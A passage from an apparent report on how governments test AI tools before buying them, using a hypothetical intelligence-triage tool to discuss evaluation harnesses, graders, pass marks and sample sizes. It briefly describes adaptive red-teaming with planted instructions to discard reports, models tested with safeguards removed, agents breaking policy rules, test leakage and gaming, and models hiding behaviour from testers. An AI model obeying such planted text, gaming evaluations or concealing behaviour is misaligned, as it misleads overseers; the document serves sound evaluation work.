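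The same study shows how a weaker model can meet a prohibition that a stronger one breaks. An airline's rules might forbid its AI agent to cancel a trip once the passenger has flown part of it. Developers can put this rule in the model's instructions, which the model may not follow, or they can add a few lines of ordinary code that check the flight's status and block the cancellation regardless of the model's output. Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements from three sets of tasks and judged that such code could enforce 93 of them. When those rules appeared only in the instructions, agents broke at least one in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the setup. Checks in code removed a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before.

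Language models wrote the requirements in one of the three sets, so the share of rules that code can enforce might differ in a real agency. Code also cannot enforce every requirement. For example, no check can make the triage tool recognise a relevant report, so the agency still depends on the model for that.

### Tests of what a model could enable

Governments also test models to find out what they could help anyone do, including a terrorist or a hostile state. This testing has little to do with buying the models, but an official might mistake the result for approval, especially when the testing body belongs to the same government.

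In the United States, much of this work falls to a small centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government evaluators test models before public release. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, which it has since renegotiated, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

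Developers often give the centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This makes sense for testing what a model could do for someone who had stolen it or bypassed its refusals. But a buyer will normally run the model with its safeguards on and with more software around it, so the evaluators have not tested the system the buyer will use.

A high score can also count against a system, depending on the requirement. DualChem, a benchmark that the company Scale AI developed with the centre, contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran about 30 leading models on it. They generally got half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. A chemist choosing an assistant would want the highest score available, but the same score would alarm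 an official worried about chemical weapons, because it suggests that the model could give a novice more help.

Some of these tests do compare a model's result with a fixed threshold. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, provides for a classified benchmark of models' ability to conduct cyber operations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that a model above the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Participating developers are then asked to give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners".

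This threshold marks how dangerous a model could be, so it is not a requirement for any particular job, though it resembles one. A model below it may be hopeless at triage, and an agency would be wise to restrict what a model above it can connect to, even if that model is excellent at triage. Such a result is still useful to the agency because it shows how much damage the model could do if its other safeguards failed.

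Outsiders cannot easily judge these tests. An official told Semafor that the White House had finished its voluntary testing framework by the 1 August deadline, and Semafor expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House still had not published it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It wants federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory to assess the models, with cleared agencies keeping the final decision. It accepts that this would take more time and money.

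The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has since become less open. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, said that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Buyers who relied on its public reports therefore have less information than before. Two anonymous former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could soften the centre's findings, while others think it might bring more influence and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

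A model's general ability is not a reliable guide to how dangerous it is. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) criticise American policy for treating the computing power used to train a model as a measure of the threat it poses. Ukraine's military, they note, uses models with only millions of parameters, roughly a thousandth of the size of the smallest large language models, on modest hardware. Their subject is weapons control, but the example is also useful to buyers because it suggests that a small specialised model may be what a narrow military task needs, even if it would come last in a general ranking.

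### What general scores are good for

The main advantage of general scores is that they save the buyer time and money. In the triage example, marking one day's reports by hand would take 500 analyst-shifts. The agency can reuse those marked reports for every candidate, but someone must still install each model on a secure network, check it and negotiate with its supplier. No agency can do this for a hundred models. By contrast, somebody else has already paid for the benchmark results, and a buyer can read them in an afternoon.

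The scores are also comparable, at least when testers use the same harness, so they are suitable for shortlisting models. The Ministry of Defence's AI Model Arena serves a similar purpose. A model that reads Arabic badly in general is unlikely to triage Arabic reports well, and there is little point in using analysts' time to confirm it.

Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models can "overfit" to widely distributed tests, learning the test better than the skill it is meant to measure. Fenkell's company makes tests for governments, so he has an interest in saying this, but the problem is well known. One remedy is to keep the questions secret. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Scores from such a platform should be harder to inflate, but they will still be general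 scores.

General ability often predicts performance on particular tasks. Despite their criticism, Gupta and Reddie recount research that found that broad performance rises fairly steadily with a model's size, training data and computing power. Hong and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When they replaced OpenAI's GPT-4o with its stronger successor GPT-5 on a benchmark for customer-service agents, the share of runs that broke a safety or security requirement fell from 52% to 20%.

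That is a large improvement from choosing a better general model, but both models would still fail a prohibition that tolerates at most one breach in a thousand runs. Both are old by late 2026, and current models may break fewer rules. The comparison covers only one pair of models on one benchmark, so it shows that a stronger model can be better at keeping rules, but not how reliably a general score predicts this.

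In the DualChem results, models usually answered questions even when they identified possible harmful uses. Scale's researchers had expected them to weigh the risk against the benefit. Tests of knowledge may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will behave.

An agency could estimate how well general scores predict triage performance by comparing many models' general scores with their results on its own reports. Suppose it found a strong correlation of 0.8. If both sets of results followed bell curves, the model with the higher general score would still be worse at triage in about one pair out of five. The prediction would be weaker among shortlisted models, because they all score well and differ by small amounts, like the half a point between A and B. Even a perfect correlation would only rank the candidates correctly. The agency still wouldn't know which of them, if any, catch 95% of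 relevant reports.

It makes sense to shortlist several models instead of taking the one with the highest general score, and to include a cheap specialised model if there is a plausible candidate. If two models meet every requirement, a higher general score is a reason to pay more only if the agency expects to need the extra ability for other work.

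## How is a requirement turned into a test?

The triage agency now has a requirement and a shortlist of tools, and needs a test that shows which, if any, meets the requirement. It will probably have to build most of the test itself, because nobody else has its reports, analysts or priorities. It must first work out which tasks represent the mission and in what conditions to run them. It then needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, a stock of test material, something to compare the results with, and a pass mark set before anyone sees the results.

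### Mystic Depot

American officials would like to do part of this work once and share it. In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for proposals under the name Mystic Depot. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026) reports that the two offices want both a harness that can test any supplier's AI system and benchmarks that follow the government's own criteria. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024) had already covered such a harness for the Pentagon.

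The harness would consist of an interface to the model, an engine that runs the tasks, a scoring system, a reporting layer and continuous monitoring. It has to work on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks. Officials intend to use it across many programmes, which is sensible because feeding in reports and recording the output is much the same job for every triage tool. Agencies cannot share the benchmarks as widely, because a test that uses intelligence reports does not help them choose software for scheduling aircraft repairs.

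DIU also wants "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors", according to Michael Peck, a correspondent for Defense News. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another suggest that this is hard to achieve, because results can depend heavily on the harness. A harness that replaces each supplier's own software with a standard set treats all the models alike, but it doesn't test the system that the agency will run. To test the triage requirement, the harness should feed reports into each complete tool and record which ones the tool forwards, without changing anything in between.

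Companies had 13 days to respond. No contract award or test results seem to have become public since. Mystic Depot is therefore good evidence of what officials think a test should contain, but not yet evidence that anyone can deliver one. DIU writes its notices as broad problem statements to leave room for solutions it did not foresee, so much would depend on the winning proposal.

### Tasks and conditions

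Bidders have to explain how they would identify the capabilities that matter for a mission and break them into measurable tasks. For example, a tool that triages reports must at least read three languages, match differently spelled names, and judge whether a report bears on the agency's current priorities. Testers can write a small task for each capability, such as finding one person under four Arabic spellings of their name.

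These small tasks help explain failures, but a tool can do well on all of them and still fail the requirement. Suppose a tool succeeds at each of the three tasks 98% of the time, forwards a relevant report only if it succeeds at all three, and makes errors on the three that are independent. It will catch about 94% of relevant reports, below the 95% threshold. The tool therefore has to be judged on the whole task, in which it receives a day's reports and forwards no more than 2,000.

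Testers also have to turn the declared operating conditions into a test plan. Three languages, four sources, normal and peak volumes, and good and bad network connections make 48 combinations. For conventional equipment, testers would try a well-chosen selection and estimate the results for the rest. The Department of Defense warns that, with machine learning, such estimates tend to make a system look more predictable than it is. The agency should directly test any combination for which a wrong estimate would have serious consequences.

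For Mystic Depot, officials want to simulate "operational stress and network degradation in a controlled, reproducible environment". Testers can then give every candidate the same outage. They might cut a triage tool's connection to the agency's database of names for four hours and then restore it. If the tool silently discards reports that arrive during the outage, it would lose about 17 relevant ones. Yet a tool that normally catches 96% of relevant reports would still catch more than 95% over the month and meet the requirement. An agency that cares about outages therefore needs a separate requirement, such as one that the tool hold the reports and warn the analysts.

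The test conditions also include opponents, so the harness has to support automated red-teaming, in which software plays the attacker and sends the system hostile inputs. A fixed list of attacks is fair to all candidates and easy to repeat, but real opponents change their approach when one fails. The Department of Defense describes sequential tests that similarly use the result of each attempt to shape the next. If a tool ignores a planted English sentence telling it to discard other reports, the attacking software might try the same sentence in Russian, then hide it in a table. Such tests need a simulated environment that the department has accredited as realistic enough, and building one takes time and money. It makes sense to use the fixed list to compare candidates and adaptive attacks to find faults.

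### The test oracle and the test material

A test oracle is whatever the tester uses to decide whether an output or action was correct. Testers can check the cap of 2,000 reports a day with a counter, and the rule against sending reports outside the agency with network logs. The agency's review panel decides whether a report is relevant, but the panel is slow, expensive and sometimes divided. Later events can help, for instance when an arrest shows that an old report mattered. But it is unfair to judge the tool by hindsight if no analyst could have recognised the report's importance on the day it arrived.

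Marking a full day's reports would take 500 analyst-shifts, and a small random sample would contain hardly any relevant ones. The agency could instead use pooling, a compromise that researchers have long used to test search engines. The panel reads every report picked out by at least one of several methods, such as the candidate tools, a keyword search and some analysts' own searches, and treats the rest as irrelevant. Marking a pool of 6,000 reports would take 30 shifts.

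Pooling doesn't count relevant reports that every method misses, so all the tools look better than they are. Testers can estimate how many relevant reports are missed by planting some that they know to be relevant and checking how many reach the pool. The people who write the planted reports should not have seen the tools at work, or they may unconsciously write reports that are easy for the tools to find.

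Rare cases need extra test material. If only five relevant reports a day are in Russian, testers may want to collect several months' worth. They should then report the Russian result separately and give those reports their normal weight in the overall figure. Without that weighting, the overall figure would measure performance on a mix of reports that the agency never receives.

### Baselines

A baseline is a result to compare the tool's result with, and the most useful one comes from the agency's current process. *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, from the newsletter tairc, advises buyers to record what better performance would mean and how they will measure it against that process. Otherwise, a supplier can demonstrate speed and fluency without showing that the product improves the agency's work.

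In an announcement quoted by Peck, DIU calls for evidence of "whether human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". In the triage example, humans alone, AI alone, and the human-AI team might each have to produce a daily list of no more than 150 reports (an invented figure) for senior officials.

| Who compiles the list | Relevant reports on it, out of 100 |
|---|---|
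| Analysts with the present keyword search | 60 |
| The tool alone | 78 |
| Analysts with the tool | 86 |

The team does better than either the analysts or the tool alone, but it does not meet the earlier requirement to pick out 90. The responsible official might still field the tool, because 86 is far better than 60. If the tool alone had picked out 89, the analysts would be making the results worse, and the agency would want to know why they were rejecting good reports.

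Analysts remember what they have read, so the same person cannot fairly judge the same reports twice. Testers can divide the reports into two batches. Half the analysts use the tool on the first batch and the keyword search on the second, and the other half do the reverse. All the analysts need some practice with the tool beforehand, or the comparison will mostly measure their unfamiliarity with it.

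ExecutiveGov reports that Mystic Depot's benchmarks should also have baselines from open models, which anyone can download. The government can keep a copy of such a model and rerun it next year, so any change in its score would come from a change in the test. The baseline also helps show how difficult the requirement is. If a free model already meets it, the agency should ask what it would gain by paying a supplier.

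### Fixing the pass mark in advance

According to Peck, bidders for Mystic Depot must establish what counts as a good score. ExecutiveGov adds that the benchmarks must distinguish between levels of performance. This helps in ranking products, but a test for a requirement must be most precise near the threshold. The triage agency gains little from a test that separates poor tools from mediocre ones if the test cannot distinguish 94% from 96%.

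Once the results are in, the supplier wants a sale, the project team wants to finish, and there is usually some defensible way of scoring that makes a narrow failure into a pass. Suppose a bad tool has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the agency runs five independent tests and relies on the best result, the chance rises to about 23%. Alternative ways of scoring the same test overlap, so choosing among them raises the chance by less, but still in the tool's favour. To prevent this, the agency can write down several decisions besides the threshold itself:

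- which version of the tool, with which settings, the verdict will cover
- how to count crashes, late answers and reports on which the panel disagrees
- how many reports testers will use, and when they will stop (the next section covers the numbers)
- whether the supplier may try again after a failure, and with what new material
- who may change any of this, and how they must record the change

In American programmes, the obvious place to record these decisions is the Test and Evaluation Master Plan, which sets out what a programme will test and how. Pistillo and Stix suggest using it to record the results an agency expects from tests for scheming, along with a minimum procedure for each test. It would suit the triage tool's 95% figure equally well.

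Pistillo and Stix also want contracts to include expected test results. The Pentagon buys many AI prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, which leave most terms open to negotiation. In June and July 2025 it used them to commission prototypes from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. DIU also uses these agreements. If an agency chose the supplier competitively and the prototype succeeds, American law lets it award the production contract without another competition. A lot of money can therefore depend on the definition of success. Pistillo and Stix would define it partly by the expected test results, and would award the production contract only if the prototype achieves them.

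Writing the pass mark into the contract would give it much more force than a line in a plan, and an agency could do this without waiting for new government-wide guidance. But the supplier helps to negotiate the contract, and if it is one of the few companies able to build the system, it may bargain for an easy pass mark. The supplier will also tune its product to whatever measure the contract rewards. The agency should therefore put the measure, the pass mark and the scoring rules in the contract, and keep the test reports to itself.

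### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing takes place under controlled conditions while engineers can still change the system. The Department of Defense uses it to characterise performance and risk, and to inform engineers and acquisition managers. In the triage case, testers can run marked reports through the tool on an isolated network, plant hostile text and cut connections without disrupting real work. They can also investigate the cause of any failure.

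They may still struggle to reproduce the failure because, as the department points out, they may be unable to recreate the model's input exactly. It helps to record precisely what reached the model, including any stray characters that other software added.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office divides its test strategy guidance into four areas: the model, its integration with other software, its use by people, and operational testing. For models, as Pistillo and Stix quote it, the guidance recommends measuring uncertainty, or the "level of confidence users should have in the outputs of a model". Testers of the triage tool could collect the reports it rates as 80% likely to be relevant and check that about 80% of them are. In integration testing, they might find that the agency's software strips out the Arabic text before the model receives it, and in tests with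 analysts, that the analysts distrust correct results.

Working outwards like this makes it easier to trace a bad result to its source. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a model to a system, and then to several agents together, adds many more sources of variation. In the same piece, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said it was very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the tested settings.

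Operational testing reduces the problem that Mallen describes, because the agency's own analysts use the tool on ordinary shifts with the day's reports. But testers can't cut off an operational network at will, and a serious attack may not happen during the trial. The panel also still has to mark the reports afterwards.

Pistillo and Stix recommend starting operational tests with unclassified information, few permissions and little at stake, then gradually moving to more consequential work. A system that showed any worrying behaviour would go back to developmental testing. The triage tool might begin with foreign news reports, move on to secret reports while the old keyword search keeps running alongside, and only then replace the search. The early stages are safe partly because they are unlike the real job, so good results there should count for little towards the verdict.

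Benchmarks could become a regular part of both kinds of testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon formally adopt them, partly to screen out weak systems before deployment.

### Secret data and leaked test items

Suppliers often cannot see the data their products must work on. One remedy is to bring the product to the data, which is why Mystic Depot's harness has to run on air-gapped computers and its benchmarks have to cover unclassified, secret and top secret work. The supplier must then agree to install its model on the government's machines or in a classified cloud. Even then, the agency may be unable to show the supplier the reports its tool missed.

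The supplier can use an unclassified version of the test to find and fix faults. For this version, analysts write invented reports with the same languages, formats and difficulties as the real ones. Invented reports tend to be tidier than real ones, so the agency should run several tools on both versions and compare the results. If the results differ much, the unclassified version is still useful for finding faults, but it cannot be used to judge whether a system meets the requirement.

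Test items can also leak into training data, after which a model may reproduce memorised answers instead of working them out. To avoid this, NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which began in July 2026, uses exclusive data. Under its road map (NIST, 2026), data providers submit a task and an original dataset that nobody else can obtain, and model providers submit models. NIST runs the models on the data and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The evaluation started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests. The first three, described in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

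This arrangement is attractive for a public body with good data but no test laboratory, though NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, and say that a result is not an endorsement. It would not suit the triage agency's secret reports, because NIST protects submissions only as controlled unclassified information and publishes the results. The agency could instead set up the same arrangement on its own network.

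A test set becomes less secret with use. If testers send reports to a model on the supplier's servers, the supplier then has them. Even if the reports never leave the agency, a supplier that submits ten versions and learns the score of each can gradually fit its product to the test. DIU asks bidders for benchmarks that resist gaming and for a way of maintaining them. For the triage agency, the simplest way is to retire old reports and add recent ones. If a tool catches 98% of the relevant reports in a two-year-old set but 91% in last month's, the old set may have leaked, or the subject matter may have changed. To check for a leak, testers can rewrite some of the old reports with new names and wording and see whether the tool's results fall.

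### Experts and automated graders

Of the day's 100,000 reports, the agency's two senior analysts each marked 100 as relevant, and 90 of these were the same. They therefore agree on 99.98% of all the reports, but that figure is almost meaningless because nearly all the agreement is on reports that are obviously irrelevant. Of the 110 reports that at least one of them marked, they agree on 82%, and the agency should publish this figure beside the tool's score. A written marking guide with examples should raise the analysts' agreement. Panel members should mark reports separately before they discuss them, so that the most senior person doesn't settle every case.

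Human marking is so slow that testers increasingly use a language model as an automated grader. When relevant reports are rare, even a small grader error rate can invalidate the test. Suppose a grader recognises 99% of relevant reports and wrongly marks 1% of irrelevant ones as relevant. In a day's traffic, it would mark 99 relevant reports and 999 irrelevant ones as relevant. Model B from the previous section, which catches 96% of relevant reports, would appear to catch about 10% if its errors were unrelated to the grader's.

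Related errors can be worse, because they make a bad tool look good. If a tool catches only 90 of 100 relevant reports, and the grader overlooks six of the ten the tool missed, perhaps because both use the same underlying model, the grader will count only 94 relevant reports. The tool then scores nearly 96% (90 of 94) and passes. The agency should at least use a grader from a different model family and have people mark a sample that includes reports the tool rejected.

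If testers know a grader's error rates, they can correct for them. Take the general assistant that may give seriously wrong answers no more than 2% of the time. Suppose its grader flags 90% of serious errors and also 3% of good answers. The true error rate is then

> (share of answers flagged − 3%) ÷ (90% − 3%)

If an assistant's true error rate is exactly 2%, the grader will flag about 4.7% of its answers, and the formula corrects this to 2%. But a small mistake about the grader's error rate can change the result a lot. If the grader actually flags 4% of good answers, the same 4.7% implies a true error rate of about 0.9%. Testers therefore have to measure the grader's errors on material like that in the test, and measure them again whenever someone changes the grader.

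It is often safer to use the grader to choose which answers people check. In a monthly sample of 500 answers, the grader would flag about 24. The panel could read those in full, plus a random selection of the rest to look for errors the grader missed. A later section covers the harder task of grading an agent's whole sequence of actions.

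## How much testing does a verdict need?

The triage agency's testers must show with 95% confidence that the tool forwards at least 95% of relevant reports. They need at least 59 relevant reports to do this, and may need thousands if the tool is good but imperfect.

### A test without a miss

A tool that catches exactly 95% of relevant reports, each independently of the others, will catch two in a row about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95) and *n* in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ. For 59 reports, this probability is 4.8%, and it is even lower for a worse tool. If a tool catches all 59, we can therefore say with "95% confidence" that its true rate is above 95%, meaning that a tool with a rate of 95% or lower would catch them all less than one time in 20.

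The same reasoning works for any success rate R and any level of confidence C. The chance that a system with success rate R gets through *n* trials without a failure must be no more than 1 − C:

> Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C, so n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

Testers round the result up to a whole trial.

| Success rate to show | Trials without a failure, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
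| 99.9% | 2,995 |

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answers. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*.

About 59 relevant reports reach the agency every 14 hours, but only one report in 1,000 is relevant. To find 59 of them by random sampling, the panel would have to read about 59,000 reports. That would take 295 analyst-shifts, or a month's work for all ten analysts.

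The formula also applies to the cap of 2,000 forwarded reports a day, with each day counted as a single trial. If the tool stays under the cap for 30 days, testers can conclude only that it exceeds the cap on fewer than about one day in ten. Testers can count the reports without reading them, so they can replay 59 days of stored traffic instead.

### The buyer's risk and the supplier's risk

The buyer's risk is the chance of accepting a system that falls short of the requirement. The supplier's risk is the chance that the buyer rejects a system that meets it. The 59-report test keeps the buyer's risk below 5% but does not limit the supplier's. A tool with a true rate of 96% would catch all 59 reports only about 9% of the time. Yet this tool is good enough, because about 3,000 relevant reports arrive each month and it would catch fewer than 95% of them in only about one month in 400.

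A fairer test allows some misses and uses more reports to compensate. Testers can allow one miss in 93 relevant reports, or two in 124, and still keep the buyer's risk at 5%. To give the 96% tool an 80% chance of passing, they need many more. The normal approximation, which treats the number of catches as following a bell curve, gives:

> n ≈ [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.96 × 0.04)) ÷ (0.96 − 0.95)]² ≈ 2,700

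The 1.645 sets the buyer's risk at 5%, and the 0.842 sets the supplier's risk at 20%. The tool passes if it catches at least 95.7% of the 2,700. Random sampling would require the panel to read 2.7 million reports, which would take the ten analysts nearly four years, working every day.

| Tool's true rate | Chance of catching 59 out of 59 | Relevant reports needed for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
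| 96% | 9% | about 2,700 |
| 97% | 17% | about 630 |
| 98% | 30% | about 250 |
| 99% | 55% | about 120 |

The numbers in the last column fall quickly because the formula divides by the square of the tool's margin over the threshold. This is another reason to prefer a tool that comfortably exceeds the requirement. Model B from the earlier comparison, at 96%, needs about 2,700 relevant reports. Model A with its new cut-off might reach nearly 99%, and would then need little more than 120.

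A test can estimate a failure rate precisely and still be unfair to a system that meets the requirement. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), on testing safety-related AI, gives a formula for the number of random cases needed to estimate a failure rate to within a chosen margin. Estimating a 4% miss rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,540 relevant reports. But the system passes only if its observed failure rate is below the limit by at least that margin. With a 5% limit, the cutoff is 4%, so a tool that really misses 4% would pass only about half the time.

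Some results justify neither a pass nor a fail. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, therefore adds a third verdict, "inconclusive". In its example, testers run an agent 50 times against a pass-rate threshold of 85%. The results are compatible with a true pass rate as low as 78.9%, so they cannot confirm that the agent meets the threshold. Under the triage requirement, testers must *show* compliance, so a tool with an inconclusive result cannot enter service yet.

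Officials will then be tempted to ask for more trials, which is safe only if they planned for them. Suppose testers start with 59 reports and allow no misses. If the tool misses one, they extend the test to 93 reports and allow one miss. If it misses another, they extend it to 124 and allow two. Each test alone has a buyer's risk of 5%, but together they give a tool whose true success rate is exactly 95% about a 9% chance of passing. Sequential tests designed with stricter limits at each stage keep the total risk at 5% and still end early when a tool is very good or very bad.

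A 95% confidence level also does not mean that a tool that passed has a 95% chance of being good. If 100 tools take the 59-report test, and ten catch 99% of relevant reports while the other 90 catch 94%, five or six of the good tools and two or three of the bad ones will pass, so nearly a third of the tools that pass will be bad. An agency that tests many weak candidates needs stronger evidence about any that pass.

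### Related reports and repeated runs

The formula holds only if the trials are independent, but reports often come in groups. Five reports might describe the same meeting or come from the same source, and a tool that misses one will probably miss others. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. For groups of five with a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so 59 reports provide about as much evidence as 27 independent ones. If the tool catches them all, testers can claim a rate of about 89% instead of 95%. To support the original claim, they need about 130 reports in 26 groups.

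Testers can also create related trials by running a model several times on the same item. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's published description of Claude 2, an old model. Anthropic tried 328 harmful prompts, sampled five responses to each, and counted four prompts as failures. The 1,640 responses were not independent trials. For one of the failed prompts, about half the responses were bad. Because Anthropic counted failed prompts rather than bad responses, a reader cannot work out how often a user would receive a bad response.

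*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, running each problem five times under each of two prompts. On about 80% of problems, a model succeeded every time or failed every time. For the median model, the correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.744, so 495 runs (five per problem) gave about as much information as 125 independent ones. Treating all the runs as independent made the margin of error about half as wide as it should have been for predicting results on new problems.

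Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margin by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend doing two or three runs, mainly to see how much the results vary, and spending the rest of the budget on new problems. They tested only programming, at a setting with fairly little randomness, and repetition would be more useful if the output were more random. For the triage agency, running the tool again is much easier than finding another relevant report, so a few repeat runs are worthwhile, but they cannot replace the extra reports.

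Studies disagree about how much scores vary from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature zero, which in theory removes randomness from the model's output. Scores on individual tasks can vary widely. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, reports that one model scored 0.80 on a task in one run and 0.10 in another.

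By contrast, *Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-centred language models, found that almost 90% of its benchmark results varied by less than a point across three runs. The largest variation, up to 4.2 points, was on a benchmark with only 100 questions. The difference in tasks probably explains much of the difference between the studies. An agent works through many steps, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that small early differences grew into different strategies. A triage tool that scores each report once should vary less, but a variation of one point is still enough to move its result from 95% to 96%.

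How the agency will use the tool determines which success rate matters. One agent in the coding study solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5% on every one of five attempts. The triage tool reads each report once, so the average is the right figure. For a general assistant that several officials ask the same question, the rate of success on every attempt may matter more. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat consistency between runs as separate from average success. They tested 15 models released over two years and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. A buyer should therefore not assume that a newer model will be much more reliable.

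### Other ways the calculation fails

The reports used in a test may differ from those the tool receives in service. If they do, a larger sample of the same mix only gives a more precise estimate of performance on the test. If a tool catches 98% of relevant reports in English and Arabic but 70% of those in Russian, it will score 96.6% on a test in which 5% of the relevant reports are Russian. If a crisis raises the Russian share to 20%, the same tool will catch 92.4%.

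Kaur compared the prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. By two measures of similarity in wording and meaning, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmarks may still be good tests of an attack, since most of the real queries came from ordinary users. But without some reason to think that the test resembles actual use, a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in service.

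If a tool must pass ten separate tests, each at 95% confidence, the buyer's risk remains below 5%, because a tool that breaches any one requirement has less than a 5% chance of passing that test. But the supplier's risk rises sharply. A tool with an 80% chance of passing each test has only an 11% chance of passing all ten, if the results are independent.

The buyer's risk rises if officials act on each language's verdict separately. Suppose the agency tests the tool in ten languages and approves it for each one it passes. A tool that falls just short in every language has about a 40% chance of passing in at least one. Testers can bring that chance below 5% by requiring 99.5% confidence for each language, which takes 104 catches without a miss instead of 59.

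An opponent causes a different problem, because he does not choose his reports at random. Suppose the tool fails on a particular page layout, which appears in one relevant report out of 200. In a random test, this weakness lowers the tool's score by half a percentage point. Once the opponent finds the weakness, he can use that layout for everything he writes, and the tool will catch none of it.

Testers therefore need people who look for the worst case, but they should count the attempts carefully. According to Kaur, an attacker who tries 100 inputs, each based on what he learned from the last, has made only one trial. The value of that trial depends on how well the attacker distinguishes bad systems from acceptable ones. Suppose a team breaks 90% of systems that have a serious weakness and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break the triage tool, the odds that the tool has such a weakness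 fall by a factor of nine. If the team instead broke 90% of weak systems and 85% of acceptable ones, even five independent failures would lower the odds by less than that.

Kaur's rates are illustrative, and an agency would have to measure its own team's rates. It could secretly plant a known weakness in a copy of the tool and see how often the team finds it. This would also help with contracts that limit how many faults a team may find, because officials would know whether the team was competent. Behaviour that a model hides from its testers is harder to deal with, and a later section covers it.

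### Failures too rare to count

The triage tool must never send report contents outside the agency's network. If it processes 10,000 reports without a leak, testers can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that its leak rate is below 0.03%. At 100,000 reports a day, that could still mean up to 30 leaks a day. To show with the same confidence that the tool leaks less than once a year on average, testers would need three years of traffic without a leak. For any rare failure, they need a failure-free record about three times as long as the shortest average gap between failures they will accept.

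The best-known statement of this limit is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report in which Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

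Real cars would probably have some fatal crashes, so the number of test miles needed is much larger. Suppose the cars are 20% safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock found that a test of about 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance of showing that they are safer at all. Raising the chance to 80% takes more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. For cars that are only 5% safer, the figure is 215 billion miles. The triage tool's 2,700 reports come from the same kind of calculation, and the number is large because the tool, too, is only slightly better than it has to be.

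Less serious failures are easier to measure because they happen more often. About 1.6 million miles without a reported crash, a month's driving for the fleet, would show that the cars crash no more often than human drivers. The mileage needed also depends heavily on what a buyer asks testers to prove. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, used a different criterion for fatal crashes and concluded that millions of miles would typically be enough, though Sweden, where human drivers already have very few fatal crashes, would require 1.9 billion. Because his criterion was different, his lower figures do not refute the RAND calculation.

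Tests of language models run into the same limit. Kaur examined eight sets of safety tests. The largest has 2,100 items, and one widely used set has 520. If a model behaves harmfully on one prompt in 1,000, it has a 59% chance of passing all 520. A clean result is therefore weak evidence against failures this rare. But a model that fails on one prompt in 100 has only a 0.5% chance of a clean result. Clean results can therefore be good evidence against common failures, which is why Kaur rejects the view that they are worthless.

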